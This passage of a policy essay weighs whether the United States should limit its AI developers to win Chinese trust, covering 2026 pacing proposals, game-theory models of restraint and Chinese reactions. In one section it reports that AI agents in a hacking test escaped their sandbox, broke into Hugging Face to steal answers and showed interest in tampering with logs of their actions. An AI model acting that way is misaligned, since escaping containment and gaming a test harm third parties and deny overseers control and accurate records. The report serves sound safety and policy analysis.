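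The Center's broader principle is better supported. American developers have had to delay or withdraw models under government pressure, while the framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. Chinese commentators who describe American companies as unrestrained are ignoring this. But if the United States already binds its own companies more tightly than Chinese ones, and Beijing is still unconvinced, more rules of the same kind may not help much. Published rules might be more persuasive than informal pressure, because Chinese officials could read them and see whether Washington enforced them.

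A law could also treat every developer alike. Tech Policy Press describes a certification system in which auditors would test all AI models against neutral technical standards. American cloud providers and sites that host models would have to check that foreign open-weight models had passed. China might then adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. This system would meet the literal demand for equal treatment. But Yuyuantantian also wants a definition of a genuine safety threat that both countries accept, and Beijing could easily see an American certificate for Chinese models as another barrier.

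### Showing Beijing what went wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI tested about 1,200 AI agents on a set of hacking problems. Some of them escaped the sealed environment meant to contain them, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated and found that at least a fifth of the agents had shown interest in tampering with the records of their actions.

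Helen Toner, who directs CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks the hack could be useful in diplomacy. The Center for American Progress quotes her as saying that "a huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what Americans are observing and what they are doing about it. The think tank suggests opening the US-China dialogue with a technical briefing on the hack and then letting Chinese officials ask questions.

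Technical reports have an advantage over warnings because Chinese engineers can check them for themselves. Admitting that its own agents committed a crime also goes against a company's interests, so a company that only wanted to frighten its competitors would be unlikely to publish such a report.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure reaches Chinese officials. According to ChinaTalk, METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August, OpenAI published its own report the same day, and both reports also came out in Chinese. Three days later Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, ran a prominent article that drew heavily on both. ChinaTalk calls the article's language strong but neutral and technical. The article described detecting such behavior as a question that safety research could no longer avoid.

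Other Chinese coverage was less encouraging. State-led accounts on Weibo, a social media site, promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and about Hugging Face turning to a Chinese one for help. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had saved the day, although Hugging Face mostly used it to investigate the attack afterwards. Yuyuantantian published its attack on Anthropic only four days after the reports. So disclosure can persuade Chinese readers that American developers are careless without persuading them that AI itself is dangerous. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that China will have to see AI safety as a domestic priority before it takes serious action. An accident in California may not be enough to make it one.

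The second half of Toner's advice, showing what the United States is doing about the problem, is currently harder to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models after the July incidents, then largely resumed it once they had strengthened their safeguards. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, points out that the public knows about the hack only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. No policy then in force to manage the risks of frontier models would have required them to tell even a government agency. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that the law also does not require companies to disclose the vast majority of the information it recommends publishing, including the principles they train their models to follow.

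Toner proposes testing the best models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, with the tests that now precede a public release. Later the government could place examiners inside the companies, as it does at the largest banks, and require them to report incidents, as some industries must report accidents. Such rules would also make disclosure more informative to China. When disclosure is voluntary, six months without a report could mean that nothing happened or that a company hid an incident. If hiding one were illegal and inspectors worked on site, a lack of reports would be better evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

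### Limits worth having anyway

Some advocates' case for limits does not depend on China's reaction. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He expects each country to reduce risks because its own security requires it, "regardless of what the other does", and treats binding agreements as a bonus. If China offered more safety in exchange for chips, Sheehan would reject the deal, because he thinks a government that treats safety as a concession will pursue it half-heartedly. The same reasoning counts against an American limit whose only purpose is to impress China.

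Sheehan also observes that China has required companies to register and test models for years without dramatically slowing innovation, which suggests that some rules in the United States wouldn't dramatically slow it either. Astral Codex Ten expects safety advocates to ask next for outside audits and location checks for chips, and guesses that these would add a burden of about 1%.

How much a limit on US developers still helps if China ignores it depends on what the limit is for. If a law makes OpenAI report an escaped agent, Americans are safer whatever DeepSeek does. But if a compute cap is meant to prevent loss of control, a Chinese developer might build the same system some months later. The cap would then have delayed the danger, which may still be useful, but not removed it. The claim that nothing is lost if China ignores the limits therefore holds much better for reporting, testing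 and security against theft than for caps.

The main difficulty is that a limit which pays for itself at home says little about American intentions towards China. A government that wanted to dominate China would also prefer not to lose control of its own models. Invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the US government really fears advanced AI. Suppose also that a government with this fear would adopt a given safety limit 60% of the time, and one without it 10% of the time. After seeing the limit, Beijing should put the chance that the fear is real at

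(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

or 72%. Now suppose Beijing also sees a 70% chance that Washington wants to hold China back, whether or not it fears AI. If that ambition makes no difference to whether Washington adopts the limit, the estimate stays at 70% afterwards. Beijing has learned a lot about American fear and nothing about American ambition.

A limit that put the American lead at risk would be more revealing. Suppose a fearful government that wants to hold China back would adopt it 40% of the time, while a fearful one with no such aim would adopt it 80% of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, Beijing's estimate that Washington wants to hold China back would fall from 70% to about 59%.

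Defenders of modest limits can reply that the limits would be useful even if they proved only that Americans fear AI. Part of China's suspicion is that Americans do not believe their own warnings. If Beijing decided that they do, it could treat the warnings as evidence about AI from people who have worked with the strongest models. Chinese officials could then tighten their own testing for China's sake, without trusting the United States. To agree to a matching cap, they would also have to believe that Washington would not exploit it. According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, China already takes the risks seriously, and the challenge is to persuade its officials that AI safety is not another name for holding China back. If so, proof of American fear would address the smaller part of the problem.

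Safety and signaling also call for different designs. A limit adopted for safety should reduce as much risk as possible for what the United States gives up, and it can work in secret, as the NSA's classified hacking tests may do. A limit meant as a signal has to be visible to China, hard to reverse and unattractive to a government that wants only to win. Quarterly tests with published results would partly serve both purposes. Lowering a ceiling further than safety requires would serve only to make the signal more convincing, and the United States would gain nothing from the extra sacrifice if China ignored it.

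Some measures would serve American interests and also benefit China. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) want the United States to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilize the Chinese government. They suggest, among other things, that Washington pay to fix security flaws in open-source software on a large scale, which would protect Chinese computers as well as American ones. The Center for American Progress wants the United States to publish its research on controlling AI even if China publishes none, partly because Chinese developers might build it into their open-weight models. Sheehan thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made models 25% safer, despite also making them 2% more capable.

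## The view that limits should bind only if China accepts the same

Many people who want to cap the capabilities of American models want the cap to bind only once China has accepted a matching one, because otherwise a Chinese developer might soon build what American developers were barred from building. Beall (2025) gave a hawkish version of this view in testimony to a House committee. He wanted the United States to outcompete China commercially and militarily, but he thought that "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived", and that a deal with Beijing might be possible if the two sides could verify it.

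In 2026 several leading developers adopted parts of this position. They differed on what they would do alone and whose cooperation they needed to do the rest.

### What the developers offered in 2026

Anthropic made the first offer on 4 June, in *When AI builds itself*. The company reported that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, and warned that AI might eventually design its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If developers had a reliable way to check on one another, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

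The condition applied to other developers in several countries, not to any government. Anthropic promised only to study verification, help build verification systems and organize discussions on its own. It argued that one company could pause immediately but would mostly just change who was in front. The wording is also loose, since "we expect that we would" is a prediction about the company's own behavior that nobody could hold it to.

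Employees of the leading AI companies published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. The first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. The letter did not specify who would slow down or when.

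Sam Altman, whose company endorsed the letter, said the day after it appeared that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he believed that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He also called for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). None of this depended on China, but Pachocki's hope that companies will slow down is weaker than a promise that OpenAI will.

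Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September separated the unilateral part from the conditional parts more clearly than any earlier statement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR's, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
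2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This depends on the other companies, and partly on governments, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Only this step depends on China.

Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in order, and that pacing does not mean halting training. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. David Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objected that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. He concluded that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He seems right about enforcement, though evaluators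 with real access could still tell outsiders things a company would rather hide.

The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk soon endorsed the essay. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) refers to "new commitments" from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but these were companies' promises about their own conduct.

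On 29 September the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that they agreed to internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, none of it legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump announced the accord and, in the same week, rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The developers had told Washington that a serious slowdown needed international agreement, but the president had little interest in seeking one.

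Amodei revised his position on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, pace frontier development, and set a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

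The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants the law to set it at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

This law would apparently not depend on China accepting the same limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei answers the usual objection by saying that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain China. He backed three export-control bills for that purpose. By December he wanted a modest slowdown at home without Chinese agreement, but would accept a pause only with it. Kowalski (2026), in *Amodei Backs an AI Pause Only if China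 Joins*, reports that he would support a verifiable global pause that included China, thinks the odds of one are very low, and believes that neither Anthropic nor the United States should stop alone. His support for a pause is a little odd, since he had called one undesirable a week earlier, but perhaps he was rejecting only the pauses he thinks are actually on offer.

None of these statements created a binding limit. Anthropic can shorten its 14-day wait, or drop it, whenever it likes.

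### The assurance game

The reasoning behind the conditional position fits a simple game in which the United States and China each choose whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The payoffs below are invented. Each pair lists the American payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

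The United States and China each do best if both restrain themselves, and each does worst if it restrains itself while the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will.

To see how sure, let *p* be the chance, in Washington's estimate, that China restrains its developers. The expected payoffs are:

restrain: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

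race: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. If Washington puts the chance that Beijing will hold back at 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so Washington races. At 70%, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so it holds back. Beijing faces the same calculation. Two governments that both want mutual restraint can therefore race only because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

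If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. Restraint is better only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + 3*p*, which would require *p* to be at least 2, an impossible value for a probability. Even if Washington were certain that China would hold back, it would get 5 by racing and 4 by restraining itself, so more trust would not make restraint the better choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison that Axios applied to the AI companies.

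Which game the two countries are playing depends mostly on what happens to the winner. If the first country to build superintelligence is likely to lose control of it, racing alone has little value, and Beall's remark about survival is apt. If the winner gets a controllable system and a lasting military advantage, 5 may be too low a value for racing alone. The developers' statements support both possibilities. Anthropic fears losing control of systems that build their successors, but it also warns that whoever keeps going while others pause "could inherit the lead".

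A conditional limit removes one of the two obstacles. If neither country's limit takes effect until both have accepted, neither risks the payoff of 0 by going first. The temptation to cheat after signing remains, and it would be strong for a government whose payoff from racing alone is 5, so the rest of the design has to address cheating.

### Writing the condition into law

A company that makes a conditional promise decides for itself whether others have met the condition, though a statute could take that decision away from it. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but did not propose answers.

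The simplest version is a trigger. Congress could ban training runs above a certain size, starting 90 days after an official certifies that China has adopted an enforceable ban of the same kind. American law has long used this device. The McKinley Tariff of 1890 let the president suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and a few other goods from countries that he judged to be taxing American products unfairly, and the Supreme Court upheld the provision two years later. Much would depend on who issued the certificate, since a president who wanted to race could refuse, and one who wanted a diplomatic success might certify too readily. Congress could give the job to an independent panel, or list in the statute exactly what China has to do.

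The trigger for limits can also be a level of danger. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which countries would agree in advance that their AI safety institutes could halt a model's development if they found the risk of losing control too high. Such a treaty may be easier to agree to than an immediate pause, because a government that doubts the danger can expect never to have to stop.

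A more demanding option for the United States is a *lapse clause*, a short unilateral limit followed by a conditional one. Congress would impose the limit at once for a fixed trial period, perhaps six months, and it would expire unless China had matched it by then. Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium on Soviet nuclear tests took this form. He stopped testing until the end of the year and offered to extend the moratorium if the United States stopped too. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training models stronger than GPT-4, but it did not require other countries to match the pause.

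*Matched steps* divide the limit into pieces. The two governments might first exchange test results for their developers' best internal models, then declare their largest data centers, then stop training runs above an agreed size. Each step would begin only after both had completed the previous one. In Osgood's GRIT, by contrast, one side keeps making small concessions for a while even if it gets no reply. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. This work could serve as an early step. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both countries, begins to examine how to prepare verification measures.

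A *release clause* frees one side from a limit if the other side breaks it, but does not force the freed side to race. Congress included one in a 1992 law on nuclear testing. The law stopped American tests for nine months, allowed a few more, and then banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. India's tests in 1998 met that condition, but the United States still did not resume testing.

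The game can show how much a release clause might be worth. Keep the difficult case, in which racing alone pays 5. Suppose the limit should last five years, one country breaks it from the first day, and the other discovers this and is released after six months, a tenth of the way through. The cheat gets 5 for a tenth of the period and 2 for the rest:

(0.1 × 5) + (0.9 × 2) = 2.3

That is well below the 4 it would have earned by keeping its word. The country that kept the limit gets (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 2) = 1.8, instead of 0. Restraint is now at least as good as racing when

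4*p* + 1.8(1 − *p*) ≥ 2.3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≥ 0.2/1.9, or about 11%. A quick release has turned a prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game that requires little trust. If discovery and release took more than 40 of the 60 months, cheating would pay again.

There are two reasons to doubt this encouraging result. First, nuclear explosions can be detected because they shake the ground, but training runs are, as Anthropic points out, much easier to hide than missile silos. Second, governments can be slow to act on a violation they have found. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, as evidence that rivals can build a verification system. But the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and did not leave the treaty until 2019, a delay as long as the entire AI limit in the example.

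The other problem is that the calculation values a six-month lead at a tenth of a five-year one. If AI systems begin to build their successors, the first six months could settle the contest, and that is when people most want a pause. Matched steps help somewhat, because a country that cheats on a small early step gains less before the other finds out.

### How much a conditional offer would tell China

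A conditional offer places no limits on American developers until China accepts. That makes it attractive in Washington but a poor signal of sincerity. A government that only wants to beat China might value racing at 2, mutual restraint at 1, and looking responsible to other countries at an extra 0.2. If *q* is the chance that China accepts, making the offer is worth *q* + 2(1 − *q*) + 0.2, or 2.2 − *q*. This is more than the 2 it would get from racing without an offer whenever *q* is below 20%. The insincere government therefore gains by making the offer if it is fairly sure that China will refuse, and it can make refusal more likely by choosing terms that China dislikes.

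A genuine offer would show China that Washington thinks an unrestrained race is bad for America, but not whether Washington would exploit Chinese restraint if it could. In the second version of the game, a government that would most like to race alone still prefers mutual restraint (a payoff of 4) to mutual racing (a payoff of 2). It would sincerely offer an enforceable deal while still wanting to cheat on it.

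"The same limit" can also mean different things. Suppose that the largest American training run so far used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest Chinese one 10²⁶ (again, these numbers are invented). If each country agrees not to exceed its own record, the United States keeps its fourfold lead. If both accept a common ceiling of 4 × 10²⁶, American developers can't scale up further, but Chinese ones may catch up.

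Amodei's plan is closer to the first. He promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". He also wants chip controls, which would weaken even a common ceiling because China might be unable to assemble the computing power to reach it. Anthropic had written in May that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that the company was proposing to keep China permanently in second place.

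Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks China would never accept that. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues for a mutual deal and wants the United States to be prepared to use threats to encourage one. Threats might get China to negotiate, but they would also confirm what Chinese critics believe about American AI policy. An agreement reached this way would have to rely almost entirely on verification and release clauses, because the threats would have done nothing to build trust. Other supporters of a conditional limit accept worse terms for the United States. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, for instance, would give up the American technological lead, which makes it more credible to China but much harder to sell to Congress.

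Supporters can point to Anthropic's unilateral six-week training delay. The delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but investors did not seem to mind. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been relieved that the delay was so short. Still, a skeptic in Beijing could easily describe the delay as good publicity.

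The best reply is that a conditional offer becomes much more informative once Congress has passed it. A statute that took effect as soon as China adopted a matching limit would test Bessent's claim that the Chinese would not pause. If China declined, Chinese officials who accuse Washington of writing rules for others would have to explain why they had turned down a rule that applied to both countries. Chinese advocates of safety would also have a concrete text to show their colleagues.

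Passing the law would also take effort even if China refused, because its sponsors would have to spend months on it and overcome opponents who think any slowdown hands victory to China. A government with no interest in restraint would be unlikely to make that effort, though it might if it were confident that China would refuse. And if China moved to accept, Congress could not repeal the law at the last minute without embarrassment. In terms of the signaling theory, the legislative effort is a sunk cost and the public commitment ties the government's hands.

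Other governments will blame China for refusing only if they find the terms fair. Beijing could reject a freeze that left it behind, or a common ceiling that came with tighter chip controls, and many countries would sympathize. A common ceiling with a published test for Chinese compliance would be harder to refuse. Starting with a six-month unilateral trial would require a sacrifice from the United States that a purely conditional offer does not, and the United States would know the size of that sacrifice in advance.

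## The view that the United States should not bind its developers

The Trump administration opposes limits on American developers whether or not China accepts them. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who has done much of the talking to China about AI, gives the simplest reason, which is that China might get ahead. In June he ranked that danger above every other risk from AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, when he ruled out a pause, he added that if China pulled away "nothing else would matter" (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Someone who believes this can think AI is dangerous and still refuse a limit, because they would expect any gain in safety to be small compared with the harm of falling behind China.

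House Speaker Mike Johnson leaves more room for safety measures. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) quotes him on 13 September asking for "some guardrails" and a meeting of industry leaders. Duster's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he warned the same day that the United States would lose the race if Congress hurried to regulate. Two days later, Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reported him saying that the companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they want to. David Sacks had made much the same suggestion. It doesn't address the problem the companies had described to Washington that summer, that none of them could slow down much while its rivals carried on.

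President Trump went furthest, writing in a post reprinted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The second claim is partly right, as the letter Anthropic received from the Commerce Department in June showed. But a president can choose not to use this power, so having it does not commit the United States to anything.

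### Whether Trump's position shifted in November

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump announced that US documents would call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). Researchers use the term for systems far beyond human ability, while Trump uses it for AI in general. When he declared on 6 November that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*), he was therefore restating his support for the industry.

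Trump sounded more cautious two weeks later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He promised to block "globalist regulation" of AI, but also said the technology had "some bad elements" and "we have to be careful", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry said he called for cooperation on super intelligence, although EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account describes no specific mechanism. In September he had told reporters that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI.

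Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. This limits how armed forces use AI, but not what companies build. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says that the agreement has nothing to do with competition, and that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. By the end of November, Trump seemed more willing to discuss AI with China, but no more willing to limit American developers.

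### China would take the benefit and give nothing back

If Congress capped American training runs, Chinese developers would gain time to catch up without giving up anything. Beijing would then have less reason to accept a cap of its own, because it would already have the American limit it wanted from a deal. This could happen even if Chinese leaders were honest and would have signed a mutual deal the year before.

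In the first version of the assurance game, this is a claim that *p*, the chance that China restrains its developers, is low. If *p* is 10%, restraint is worth 0.4 to the United States and racing is worth 2.1. But the result also depends on how much worse it is to fall behind than to keep racing. In the game, these outcomes have values of 0 and 2, but someone who expects the race to end with both countries losing control of their systems might put both at 0. Restraint would then be worth 4*p* and racing 3*p*, so restraint would be better if there were any chance that China would join in. Bessent's argument therefore holds only if China is unlikely to reciprocate and a Chinese victory would be much worse than an unrestrained race.

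There is little evidence on whether China would reciprocate if the United States bound its developers, so confident predictions either way are guesses. On 20 September Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. A day later Beijing had not said whether it would accept, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The dialogue that the two governments agreed to days later covers communication about serious incidents, so China accepts some joint measures, but these involve very little sacrifice. Neither government has offered to slow its own developers if the other does the same, and past arms-control offers have had mixed results.

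This argument is also weaker against a conditional limit, which gives China nothing until it accepts. Rejecting a conditional limit requires believing either that China would cheat without being caught or that the United States should not want mutual restraint. Trump seems to believe the latter. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said on 26 September, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

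### Limits would look like weakness

Security analysts have long worried that a concession in one dispute invites demands in the next. The economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a country's reputation for action is one of the few things worth fighting over. Yuyuantantian has demanded that Washington bind its own companies before any substantive discussion. If Congress did so a few months later, Chinese officials who favor pressure could take the credit and might make removing chip controls their next precondition.

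They could point to a recent success. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule that had extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed entities. China suspended its new controls in the same deal, but Beijing could still fairly conclude that its leverage had worked.

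Political scientists disagree about how much such conclusions matter. Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) found that leaders in several twentieth-century crises judged an opponent's threats by its power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, analyzed a large set of international disputes and found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Neither study is about a country restraining its own companies, which is quite unlike retreating in a military crisis.

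Beijing would see a limit as weakness only if it believed that Chinese pressure had caused it. A cap that the president announced at a summit after weeks of Chinese demands could give that impression, whereas a law that Congress passed after another incident like the Hugging Face hack would have an obvious domestic explanation. Washington could therefore reduce the risk of looking weak by presenting a limit as a response to danger at home, but the limit would then be a weaker signal of American intentions towards China.

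### Limits would entrench large companies or suppress open models

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting startups. The economic reasoning is sound, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and lawyers cost $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million spends 50%.

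Whether this happens depends on the law's threshold. The revenue threshold in the state laws already spares startups most of the duties, and even a threshold based on computation alone would currently spare most startups. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on the H100 chips described earlier, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. As computation got cheaper, a computation threshold would reach smaller companies unless Congress raised it.

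A compute cap would affect the largest developers first and give smaller ones time to catch up, so it should worry startups less than licensing does, unless the cap exempts existing models. If such a cap were set at 10²⁴ FLOP, the leading companies could keep selling models trained with hundreds of times as much computation, while no newcomer could legally build a competitor.

The objection about open models is harder to answer. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can strip out its safeguards. An if-then requirement for lasting safeguards would therefore effectively ban releasing the weights of any model that passed the trigger. Americans who wanted such a model might download a Chinese one instead, in which case the law would hurt American developers without removing the danger. The objection is persuasive if Chinese open models can already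 do whatever the law is meant to prevent. If they can't, the law would keep a dangerous ability off the internet until Chinese developers matched it.

### A lead buys safety

Some people oppose limits now because they take the danger seriously and want the United States to get far enough ahead that it can be careful later. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that a lead of one or two years would make AI safer. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate because they fear falling behind. A large lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. Anthropic also thinks that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

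Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test measured resistance to misuse, which is a different problem from loss of control. Two months after Anthropic published the paper, agents from OpenAI, an American developer, escaped and hacked Hugging Face.

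Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to get safety right. If the next model needs six extra months of safety work and Chinese developers continue at their usual speed, a country that starts 12 months ahead will still be six months ahead when it finishes. One that starts four months ahead will end up two months behind, so its leaders will be strongly tempted to skip the work. Anthropic does not propose in *2028* that the United States use its lead to slow down.

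A related argument against early limits is that nobody yet knows what will be needed. In *Import AI 473*, Clark summarizes a paper from RAND, a research organization that often advises the US military. The paper recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open on the way to superintelligence. A fixed cap closes off some options. But slowing down is also an option, and a country has it only if it can enforce a slowdown at home and check on its rivals. Anthropic asked for that option in its June statement on pausing, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The company's calls for a lead and for coordinated pacing are compatible, since a lead would give room to slow down.

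A lead improves safety, though, only if someone recognizes when to stop and is willing to do so. Both are doubtful, because tests can miss a dangerous ability, and a developer may be reluctant to pause for six months of safety work on the model that would most speed up its research. How the United States gets its lead also matters. Chip controls extend the lead by slowing China down, but extending it through faster American development makes dangerous systems arrive sooner.

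A national lead is also of limited use to an individual company. If OpenAI were eight months ahead of Moonshot but only two weeks ahead of Anthropic, it could stop for six months and stay ahead of China, but it would lose its customers to Anthropic. To use the national lead for safety, the United States would have to hold back all its leading developers at once, which would probably require a law. The argument is then about when to bind them, and a government that waits for the critical moment may not have time to pass that law.

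China also cannot tell from US policy whether the United States wants a lead for safety or for dominance. A government that wants a two-year lead so that it can spend six months of it on safety will tighten chip controls, try to stop distillation and reject a pause until the critical moment arrives, and so will a government that wants the lead so that it can dominate. An observer in Beijing who thinks there is a 70% chance that the US seeks dominance has no reason to change that estimate before then. Anthropic's paper does not make the motive clearer. In it, Anthropic refers to America's "tools for AI dominance" and hopes that the lead will give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade as well as AI. The lead is still growing in the paper's favorable scenario for 2028, and the paper describes the competition as having no finish line, so it is hard to tell when the US would start using its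 lead for safety.

Defenders of the lead can reply that China's beliefs matter little if China can't catch up, but that is true only if the controls work and China has no other way to respond. By the time the United States revealed which kind of government it had, it might be too far ahead for China to respond, so a cautious Chinese government would act earlier, for example by spending more on chips or stealing American models. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that a state that saw a rival nearing dominance would sabotage the rival's AI projects.

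Washington could clarify its intentions by committing in advance to how it would use its lead. Congress might, for example, require a six-month halt to larger training runs once an American model passed a published test of automated research. A government that wanted to dominate would have little reason to pass such a law, but the law would itself be a binding limit on American developers.

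## How Chinese officials and analysts have responded

The United States has never imposed a binding cap on its AI developers, so Chinese officials and analysts have not had one to respond to. They have responded instead to a pause that Anthropic would join only if its rivals did, a US order that cut foreigners off from two models, and calls for a slowdown, the best known of which came with a request for tighter chip controls. Most of these responses were hostile, and many appeared in state media. They are good evidence of the official line but weaker evidence of what officials privately believe.

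### Fudan's doubts about the June pause proposal

One of the fullest Chinese replies to Anthropic's June proposal came from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by Yao Xu and four colleagues, gives commercial, technical and national-security reasons for doubting the company.

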